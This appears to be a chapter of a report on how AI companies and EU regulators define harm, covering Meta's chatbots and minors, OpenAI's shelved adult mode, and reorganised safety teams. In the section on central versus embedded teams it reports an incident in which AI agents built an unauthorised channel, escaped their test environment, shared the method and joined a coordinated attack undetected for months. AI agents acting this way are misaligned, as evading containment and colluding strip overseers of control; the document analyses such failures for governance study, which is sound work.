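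In January 2026 a court in New Mexico made more of Meta's internal messages public. The state's attorney general had obtained them through legal discovery in a lawsuit, filed in December 2023, over the safety of children on Meta's platforms. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff warned could engage in sexual interactions. The state's filing, as quoted by Reuters, alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its integrity staff's recommendations.

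Zuckerberg's role is still disputed. He wrote none of the messages disclosed in January. In one exchange, an employee said staff had pushed hard for parental controls that would turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused and described it as Zuckerberg's decision. The messages also indicated he opposed explicit conversations with minors. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents" to give a false picture. The state did choose which messages to put in its filing, and an employee repeating what a manager said about the chief executive is weaker evidence than an instruction from him.

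Still, the messages show that senior safety staff had raised serious objections to a closely related use, whereas the leaked standards, as an approved document, suggest that the relevant departments agreed. The messages also suggest that the people who defined harm in writing were not the ones who decided who could use the product.

The week before the messages became public, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it finished the parental controls it had announced the previous October. The lawsuit covered much more than chatbots. When the trial opened in February, Meta's lawyer argued that the company had deceived nobody and had repeatedly warned users that harmful content got past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the state wanted the court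 to appoint a child safety monitor, paid for by Meta, for at least five years.

### OpenAI's adult mode, 2025–2026

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI. Hours later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Altman had not warned employees about the post. He defended the plan by saying OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

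There is a reasonable case for such a feature, since adults can legally read and write erotic fiction, and a company that refuses every such request imposes its own taste on them. There was also a commercial case. Altman reportedly suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue. Fortune (2025) cited a survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which companionship and therapy was the most common use. It also cited research suggesting that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans previously dominated, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

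In January 2026 the advisers unanimously opposed the plan, according to the Journal. They argued that erotic conversations could make users unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access them. One adviser, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Employees also raised concerns about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content, and users withdrawing from real relationships.

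The advisers could not stop the launch. OpenAI introduced them in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), saying that they would advise it and help define healthy interactions with AI, but that it remained responsible for its decisions. The company had reportedly already told them that it would launch the feature whatever they thought. By then they could still influence the safeguards, but the company was no longer asking them whether the feature was a good idea.

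The council started with eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. One of them, Sara Johansen of Stanford, later became OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The move may have brought useful expertise closer to the company's decisions, but it also made an outside adviser an employee. Moves like this are one reason people worry about the independence of company councils, even when nobody behaves badly.

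The hardest practical problem was estimating users' ages. At one point OpenAI's system misidentified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, the calculation is:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

That is the number of minors the system would treat as adults each week if the error rate applied to all of them, not the number who would try to start an erotic conversation. OpenAI could lower the number by requiring stronger evidence that someone is an adult, but the system would then wrongly block more adults. The company also had trouble allowing erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenarios and sexual content involving children. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the company planned to start with text alone.

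OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January after a leave of absence. She had opposed the adult mode. According to Landymore, OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* carried the same denial. The order of events doesn't show that her objection led to her dismissal, and the evidence behind the allegation is not public.

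OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode in early March. Its spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, including intelligence and personalisation, but still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described opposition from staff, investors and advisers, and reported that OpenAI had also shut down its video app, Sora, that week.

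Accounts differ on which reason mattered most. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* cited a Financial Times report that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. OpenAI itself had emphasised other priorities in March. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the company now wanted to wait for long-term research. All of these reasons could be true, since a company that needs to cut projects is likely to start with a controversial one that doesn't yet work.

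In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained. The objectors got what they wanted for now, but OpenAI has not published a rule for settling the question next time. It hasn't said how low the error rate for minors would have to be, or what research on dependence would have to find, before the feature could launch.

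### What made a category stick

A category of harm lasts if it keeps affecting decisions after the original dispute ends. Sycophancy and emotional reliance have lasted best because they became recurring tests. Microsoft acted on its objection by removing a feature and setting a requirement that could apply to later products. OpenAI's decision on adult mode is closer to a postponement, since new executives or a better age check could revive the feature.

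| Case | Evidence behind the objection | Pressure from outside | Position of senior people | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's language-model paper | Existing research, some of it disputed | Intense after Gebru left | Research managers opposed publication in that form | Revised review procedures |
| Microsoft's emotion recognition | Doubts about whether the feature was valid | Years of criticism | The chief responsible AI officer supported removal | Feature withdrawn from Azure Face |
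| OpenAI's sycophantic update | Testers' impressions | Users complained within days | Company approved the launch, then reversed it | A new test that can block releases |
| Meta's chatbots and minors | Warnings from child safety staff | Press, senators and a state lawsuit | Chief executive allegedly rejected some limits | Passages removed and teenagers' access suspended |
| OpenAI's adult mode | Expert judgement and age-check errors | Press, with investors reportedly opposed | Chief executive publicly supported the feature | None published, though the launch is on hold |

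Evidence helped most when it came in a form the company could use. Microsoft required its systems to be valid, and critics had a good argument that emotion recognition might not be. OpenAI's testers had only an impression, which counted for little until after the failure, when the problem became known as sycophancy. The company could then collect examples of it and score each new model. Dependence on an erotic chatbot would be much harder to test for before release, because it may take months to develop and researchers would have to follow real users.

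An executive's support also mattered, though perhaps less than expected. Crampton's position gave Microsoft's ethics office a senior advocate. But in the adult-mode case, the company put the feature on hold even though its chief executive had publicly promised it. Investors may have had more influence than the advisers, who objected in January without changing the plan. This fits what ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues about needing a powerful ally, but the ally can come from outside management.

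These cases don't fully fit the prediction that companies keep profitable harms off their lists. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, and erotic conversations were expected to bring growth, but the company began testing for sycophancy and held back the adult mode. Both decisions came after public criticism, so they are weak evidence that staff can restrain a profitable product on their own. As with the later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell what the company would have done without public scrutiny.

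All five disputes are known because they became public, so they can't show whether companies accept that something counts as harm only after newspapers write about it. All five would involve publicity even if most companies routinely accepted objections in private. A fair comparison would need records of disputes that never became news, including objections that ethics staff withdrew because they turned out to be wrong.

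Meta's standards allow a more limited comparison. When Reuters asked about several passages in the document, Meta removed those about romantic conversations with children, but Stone said it had not revised the others Reuters asked about. Publicity alone can't explain the difference, because Reuters raised all the passages at the same time. Meta was already facing a lawsuit over children's safety, and almost nobody would publicly defend the passages it removed. It had less legal risk from a chatbot's essay about race, and it did not change its definition of harm there.

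## What happened when ethics and safety teams were closed or moved

A category of harm depends on staff who test for it and raise it before a launch. Since 2019, technology companies have repeatedly closed or moved the teams that do this, in ways that headlines often fail to distinguish. In a closure, the company ends the unit and most of its members lose their posts. In a dispersal, it ends the unit but moves the people and their duties to other teams. In a change of reporting line, the team stays together but reports to someone new. Meta made a different kind of change when it automated its risk reviews, giving software decisions that people used to make.

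| Date | Team | Kind of change | Where staff and duties went | What changed afterwards in harm categories or review powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Google's external advisory council | Closure | Nobody took over its role | Nothing; it could only advise and never met |
| September 2022 | Meta's Responsible Innovation team | Dispersal | Mostly to similar work in other teams | None known |
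| November 2022 | Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | Closure | Twitter laid off nearly everyone | The team's published bias tests ended |
| March 2023 | Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Closure | Microsoft laid off the remaining staff | The Responsible AI Standard stayed in force |
| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | Dispersal | Mostly to the generative AI product group | None known |
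| January 2024 | Google's Responsible Innovation team | Dispersal | About 90% to trust and safety | None known |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Reporting line | To Google DeepMind | Google said it was standardising launch requirements |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Dispersal | To other research teams | A new board committee, later able to delay launches |
| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Dispersal | Some work to the chief economist | None known |
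| 2025 | Meta's risk reviewers | Automation | Most decisions to software and product teams | Human approval was no longer the default |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | Dispersal | To other roles | None known |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's safety teams | Reporting line | To a vice-president of research and safety | Stricter procedures from August |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness team | Dispersal, though OpenAI denies disbanding it | To separate leads under the head of safety | Stricter procedures from August |
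| September 2026 | Google's AI responsibility team | Reporting line | From Google DeepMind to global affairs | None known |

### The early closures

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member had already withdrawn. The council was due to meet four times that year and had no power to block a product, so dissolving it did not remove a check on launches. The petition was about who should advise on harm, and Google dissolved the council before its members could discuss how to define harm.

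Meta's Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who advised product teams on possible harms. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. Most members were expected to continue similar work elsewhere in the company, although Meta did not guarantee them jobs.

Twitter's ethics team left more public evidence of its work. In 2021 it tested the software that automatically cropped photographs in users' feeds and found that it somewhat favoured white people over Black people, and women over men. Twitter published the results and largely stopped using the software. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff the following week, including nearly the whole ethics team. Cuts on that scale don't show that he singled out ethics work, but no other team at Twitter announced that it would continue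 the tests.

At Microsoft, the Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the rules that the Office of Responsible AI wrote. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording of a meeting that year, an executive told staff that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in March 2023, during 10,000 job cuts across the company.

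Microsoft had gone against the team's advice at least once before the closure. The team had warned that an image generator could damage artists' livelihoods and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. According to Platformer's sources, Microsoft began testing the product with the public without adopting the suggestion.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information reported. Most members joined the group that built generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Many worked for the group whose products they might need to criticise, which made it easier to suggest improvements but awkward to argue that a product shouldn't launch.

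### Google and OpenAI in 2024

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the company's AI Principles. Its founder, Jen Gennai, left the role in January 2024. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, the company then moved 90% of her team of about 30 to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and left the other 10% in place. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The staff who moved got new managers but stayed in the global affairs division, which also included trust and safety.

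The team had limited authority even before the split. In April 2023 the New York Times reported that two of the team's reviewers had recommended against the imminent release of Bard, Google's first public chatbot, and that Gennai had removed the recommendation from their document. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether a launch went ahead.

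In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety. Pichai argued that the changes would make accountability clearer and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users. He also wrote that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming. Uniform requirements could easily matter more than where the teams sit, because they apply even to product managers who don't know the teams exist.

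OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Fortune (2024) reported that the remaining members joined broader research efforts. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

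Within ten days of dissolving the team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards. That September, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body with authority to delay a launch. But the committee cannot do the team's work. It relies on others to give it a reason to stop a release, and finding such reasons takes researchers and computing power.

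In October 2024 OpenAI also ended its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most tasks, and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. According to Fortune (2024), some of the team's work passed to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not specify how the company was redeploying the other staff. Fortune also grouped his exit with several disputes over what people at OpenAI could publish. If a researcher leaves over such a dispute, the company may still have someone assigned to the topic but lose the person most willing to discuss it in public.

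Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that people focused on safety and preparedness were being "increasingly marginalized". He also said he had no access to what the company's leaders were doing behind the scenes.

### Meta's automated reviews

NPR described a plan at Meta for software to decide on most product changes based on answers to a questionnaire. Under this plan, Meta's reviewers could keep their jobs but lose the power to block most launches.

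Under the plan, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where large platforms have stricter legal duties, according to an internal announcement that NPR obtained. The same feature could therefore get closer human scrutiny for users in Dublin than for users in Chicago.

Meta mainly argued that automation would let its experts concentrate on difficult cases. Whether it does depends on how many experts Meta keeps. Suppose ten reviewers handle 1,000 changes a year, or 100 each, and software takes over 900. If all ten reviewers stay, each has only ten changes and can study them much more closely. If only one stays, that reviewer still has 100, and no person examines the other 900. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. It did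 not publish the figures outsiders would need to calculate how much time reviewers now spend on each difficult case.

Automation also makes the questionnaire more important. A human assessor who notices an unfamiliar problem can ask about it, but software will approve a product with a serious fault if no question covers that fault. Audits of past decisions might catch the mistake if the auditors look for harms outside the questionnaire.

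### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. The company had described the team's purpose as ensuring that its systems were "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the members moved to other roles and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

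In July, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his post on an interim basis. Heidecke's responsibilities had included the tests for dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework requires. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described the change in reporting as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

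Under the new arrangement, one executive, Glaese, is responsible for both advancing research and handling objections to it. She can presumably order a model retrained without first persuading the head of another department. But she may also have to explain to her superiors why a model is late, and an objection she rejects may go no further.

Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI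 for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

According to both accounts, the work continues under separate leaders for separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Whether these leaders and their staff still form a team remains in dispute. It would help to know whether they share a budget and a manager below Jain, and who now resolves disagreements between them, but OpenAI's short statement does not cover this.

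The three areas that the spokesperson listed match the three categories that OpenAI has tracked since it dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. Theories of classification predict that a company will assign staff according to its list of harms, and OpenAI seems to have done so. It is therefore clear who should deal with a dangerous result in biology. It is less clear who would notice a harm outside the three categories, or have the time to argue for adding a fourth. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it can still act on such harms, because the model had failed tests of its behaviour, which none of the three categories covers.

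Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the chief executive decided what to do. If OpenAI kept those rules, the reorganisation affected the people who gather and interpret the evidence but did not change who makes the final decision. The Next Web overstated the change when it argued that a named team had once "owned" the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold, and that the decision now belonged to people inside teams shipping the product.

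It had been hard for outsiders to know even who led that group. In 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that Sandhini Agarwal had taken over as its leader two months earlier. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided inside OpenAI that it was hard to know what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was responsible. Staff apparently had this difficulty more than a year before anyone reported the end of Preparedness.

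OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August, less than a year after she joined, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). One person's exit is weaker evidence of a change in policy than the end of a team, since the company can appoint a successor with the same duties. Google's Ethical AI team, for example, carried on after Gebru and Mitchell left. Repeated exits are still a problem for a company that relies on personal persuasion, because each new person has to build alliances again.

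OpenAI was also losing executives who did not work on safety. The Next Web cited a count of twelve executive departures by August, and those it described included a chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told staff to concentrate on its core business. Some of the changes to safety teams may therefore have been part of a general upheaval, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI was targeting safety staff, although upheaval can disrupt safety work just as badly. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes one person who told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

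OpenAI's work was interrupted more often after it reorganised its safety staff, including by the pauses in training and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. One would not expect this if the reorganisation had been meant to weaken them. But the break-in at Hugging Face had put the company under intense pressure by then, so the better integration it promised can't fully explain the increase.

### Google's responsibility team

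In the same summer, Google planned instead to move a team of 90 from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

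Members of the team feared for their independence and their access to the people developing Gemini. Without that access, they might not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in Google DeepMind, and the company refused. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes and said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of its models and products.

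In 2024 Google moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind to be near the models, and two years later it moved responsibility staff out to bring them closer together. Both arrangements have advantages, and a company may reasonably change its mind as its models and products change. But Google did not explain in its statement why being close to the models had become less important.

The choice of division matters because of the kind of harm the team studies. Suppose its researchers find that a chatbot makes some lonely users more isolated. A lobbyist trying to persuade legislators that chatbots need no new rules would have reason to want a narrower definition of isolation or a later publication date. The researchers and the lobbyist would now work in the same division, whereas before they had different bosses below the chief executive. This conflict of interest would exist even if every manager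 behaved well. However, Google's trust and safety staff had worked in global affairs since at least 2024, and a division that deals with governments may be quick to recognise a harm that could lead to a lawsuit.

The move came during a wider reorganization at Google DeepMind. In August Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory and became its chair. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run it, report to Pichai, and be responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. They did not mention the responsibility team. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that employees had "very mixed" views of the reshuffle, and staff in London wondered whether Google was completing a shift of power to its Californian headquarters.

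While the team was part of Google DeepMind, the laboratory's head could settle disagreements between the team's researchers and Gemini's developers. With the team in another division, the two sides would probably have to negotiate or go to Pichai, the chief executive, and few researchers would take an ordinary disagreement about a test to him.

Google has kept publishing assessments since September, including its October report on Gemini 4 Argon. Publication alone doesn't show whether the team that moved saw the model as early, or in as much detail, as it would have before.

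### Close to the product or able to see the whole

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported. The interviews with ethics staff partly support this argument, because staff who joined a project at the design stage had more influence over it. A specialist who works with developers every day may catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. The Next Web made the related point that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and then forget them.

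The main objection is that some dangers cross the boundaries between teams. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of OpenAI's technical report, 1,200 AI agents built a message board to exchange information, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Some escaped from their closed test environment and shared the method, and about 700 then joined a coordinated attack. A cybersecurity specialist might have recognised the escape method, while someone who studied how agents cooperate might have worried about the message board. Each would have seen only part of the danger, which is the situation Vaughan described in her work on structural secrecy.

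Yet OpenAI still had its Preparedness team at the time, and according to The Next Web, the breakout lasted for months before anyone caught it. Having one team responsible for catastrophic risk did not guarantee that somebody would put the evidence together. The incident is a better argument for checking whether warnings reach someone who can act on them than for any particular team structure.

Moving ethics specialists from a central team to product teams also changes who judges their work. An ethicist may go from a manager who rewards well-founded objections to one whose bonus depends on the launch date. A company could reduce this problem by letting a central office appoint and evaluate the specialists in product teams. Few companies have published enough about their staffing for outsiders to know whether they do this.

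Google's 2026 move put a team that studied both weapons risks and psychological harm further from developers, but kept the team together, so its members can still compare findings. OpenAI took the opposite risk by dividing the work by subject, while promising closer contact with developers. Neither company has published evidence that its new arrangement catches more problems than the old one.

### Teams that grew or gained powers

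Microsoft kept a central office when it closed Ethics and Society. The Office of Responsible AI continued to write the company's rules and to advise on sensitive uses of its products, the process that Microsoft cited when it withdrew emotion recognition. The company said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. A year later it gave figures of more than 400 people and more than half:

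350 × 1/3 ≈ 117

400 × 1/2 = 200

Despite the layoffs from Ethics and Society, the number of full-time staff grew by roughly 80 in the year after the closure, more than ten times the number of people Microsoft had laid off from that team.

Headcount is still a poor measure of power. Microsoft could employ more people on responsible AI and still have fewer who question a product's purpose. The new staff might be engineers who build filters for known problems, whereas the old team had asked whether a product would harm artists.

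OpenAI's board committee gained a clearer power, since it can delay a launch even if the product team objects. OpenAI has not published a case in which the committee used this power against executives' wishes.

### Influence before a closure and harm after it

Some of the teams that companies closed had changed products, as Twitter's did. Others had been losing arguments for some time, as Microsoft's had over artists and OpenAI's had over computing power. A company might close a team because it was getting in the way, or because it had so little effect that no executive would defend its budget. The announcement of a closure is compatible with either reason, though critics often assume that the team had been protecting the public.

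In January 2024, Google split up the team that reviewed projects against its AI Principles, and in February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from those principles. In October 2024, OpenAI ended its AGI Readiness team, and in April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion. This timing doesn't establish cause and effect, because there is no public evidence that either team could have prevented the later change or would have tried to.

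A category of harm can also become more firmly established after a team is moved. In September 2025, according to TechCrunch, OpenAI folded the small team that shaped its models' personality, and had worked on sycophancy, into a larger training group. The next month the company announced that emotional reliance would become a standard safety test. Theories of institutional entrepreneurship would have predicted that the category would fade. It may have become more established because the company already had a definition and a test that other people could run.

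Employees at Meta continued to raise objections after the company dispersed its Responsible AI team. Two months later, child safety staff were warning colleagues about romantic chatbot characters. They recognized the harm without an ethics team, and the later trouble arose largely because other people had the power to decide.

To measure the effect of a reorganisation, someone would have to compare launch reviews from before and after it. Imagine a company whose central team objects to 20 of 100 launches in a year and gets 5 of them changed. The company then moves the staff into product teams, where they object to 10 of the next 100 launches and get 8 changed. Objections have halved, but the number of changed launches has risen by 60%. Users might be safer because the specialists now raise concerns early enough for teams to act on them, or worse off because the specialists have learned to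 object only to faults that are easy to fix.

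## Harm categories set or checked from outside the company

A company can rewrite its own list of harms, or reassign the people who maintain it, whenever its executives agree. It has less freedom once a legislature defines a harm, an industry body publishes a shared list, or an outside reviewer checks its claims. Companies still have considerable influence, because they lobby lawmakers, help write the standards, and decide what reviewers may see and publish.

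### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This broad definition gives testers little guidance, so the Act provided for a more detailed code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that a company that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the code covers.

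*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the code, starting in September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could comment. Because the experts published their drafts, outsiders can follow a category of harm from one version to the next, which they can rarely do with a company's internal drafts.

| Version | Main list of risks | Large-scale discrimination |
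|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the list, if illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four | An example to consider, not on the list |

The law firm DLA Piper summarised the six risks in the first draft as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. ACM Europe TPC (2024), a policy committee of computing professionals, asked the drafters to remove automated AI research, arguing that faster AI development should not count as a detriment to European science. The digital rights group CDT (2024) wanted the discrimination category widened. It argued that the words "large-scale" could make harm to small minorities a lower priority, and that the word "illegal" would cause trouble because nobody was sure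 how anti-discrimination law applied to these models.

Neither got quite what it wanted. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) placed automated research under loss of human oversight and kept discrimination with both qualifying words. One example it gave was a model that many organisations use to make high-stakes decisions about people. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, write that this draft had already made discrimination optional, but the draft's text commits companies to treating it as a systemic risk.

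According to the second draft, the experts who chose the risks considered how fast a harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether developers, scientists or others had already shown that they could assess it. The last criterion is sensible, since a company can't run a test that nobody knows how to build. But it also gives companies indirect influence over the law, because a harm that no developer has paid to measure is less likely to be chosen.

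### What companies asked for

After the second draft, Google and Microsoft each sent EU governments confidential papers arguing, in identical words, that discrimination belonged among the optional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, drew on these papers in their investigation *Coded for Privileged Access*. They concluded that the companies had coordinated, though both companies may have copied the same trade association.

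As Google and Microsoft had asked, the third draft moved discrimination to a group of risks for "potential consideration". A company had to consider a risk in this group further only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and judged it specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

One of the drafters' arguments for the change was that the Act refers to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, while much simpler software also discriminates. CDT replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's introductory text lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it. If that finding holds generally, at least some discrimination increases with capability.

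The drafters also thought other laws dealt with discrimination better. CDT pointed out that most of the Act's protections for rights apply to finished products, not to the models inside them. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may be unable to correct a bias that the model's developer introduced.

The drafters' remaining argument was that companies could more easily comply with a code that resembled their existing safety frameworks. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter with children's rights groups, researchers and others, objected that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. Of the drafters' three arguments, this one best fits the theory of symbolic compliance, because they openly used companies'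 definitions as a model for official ones.

The move mattered in practice because a company had to define levels of severity for each risk on the main list, including one it would treat as unacceptable. Outside assessors did not have to examine risks the company had not identified. A company that decided discrimination was not a systemic risk could therefore avoid both setting a limit for it and having an outsider assess it.

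People who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a letter to the Commission. The letter, published by Fortune (2025), warned that making such tests voluntary could let companies with extreme political positions distort European elections. CCIA, a technology lobby group, was also dissatisfied and told Euronews (2025) that serious issues remained. AI companies disagreed about which risks should be on the list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* says the company had objected to the choice of systemic risks since the first draft and wanted developers to concentrate on more immediate concerns.

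### Who had the drafters' attention

The two campaign groups found that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Around 350 other organisations could not unmute themselves in meetings and had to submit written questions through an online platform, then vote for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point to expect only minor changes.

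Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants far outnumbered developers. A Commission spokesman told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. Google was right about the numbers, but the workshops gave developers a kind of access that other participants lacked.

Developers could also refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that some officials had come to measure the code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let those companies bargain over its content. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz is a former Commission official and Oueslati works for a group that signed the joint letter, so neither is a neutral observer, but the incentive they describe is easy to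 see.

This does not prove that lobbying removed discrimination from the list. The wording of the Act gave the drafters a real argument for leaving it out, and they maintained that argument. When they finished, the experts responsible for the safety chapter still urged the Commission to apply these duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. Company pressure may have mattered most by making a narrow reading of the Act more convenient than a broad one.

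### The final four

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of the final code, specifies four systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model helps someone carry out an attack or cause an accident
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- Cyber offence: a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible
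- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

Companies must assess all four. They must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health and child sexual abuse material. They then decide which of these are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale.

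Suppose a developer finds that its new model ranks job applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from other groups, and that many recruitment firms plan to use the model. Under the second draft, the developer would have had to treat this as a systemic risk if the ranking was illegal. Under the final code, it has to consider the problem but may conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, because its older models had the same bias. It would then have no duty under this part of the code to set a limit, though it could still break other laws.

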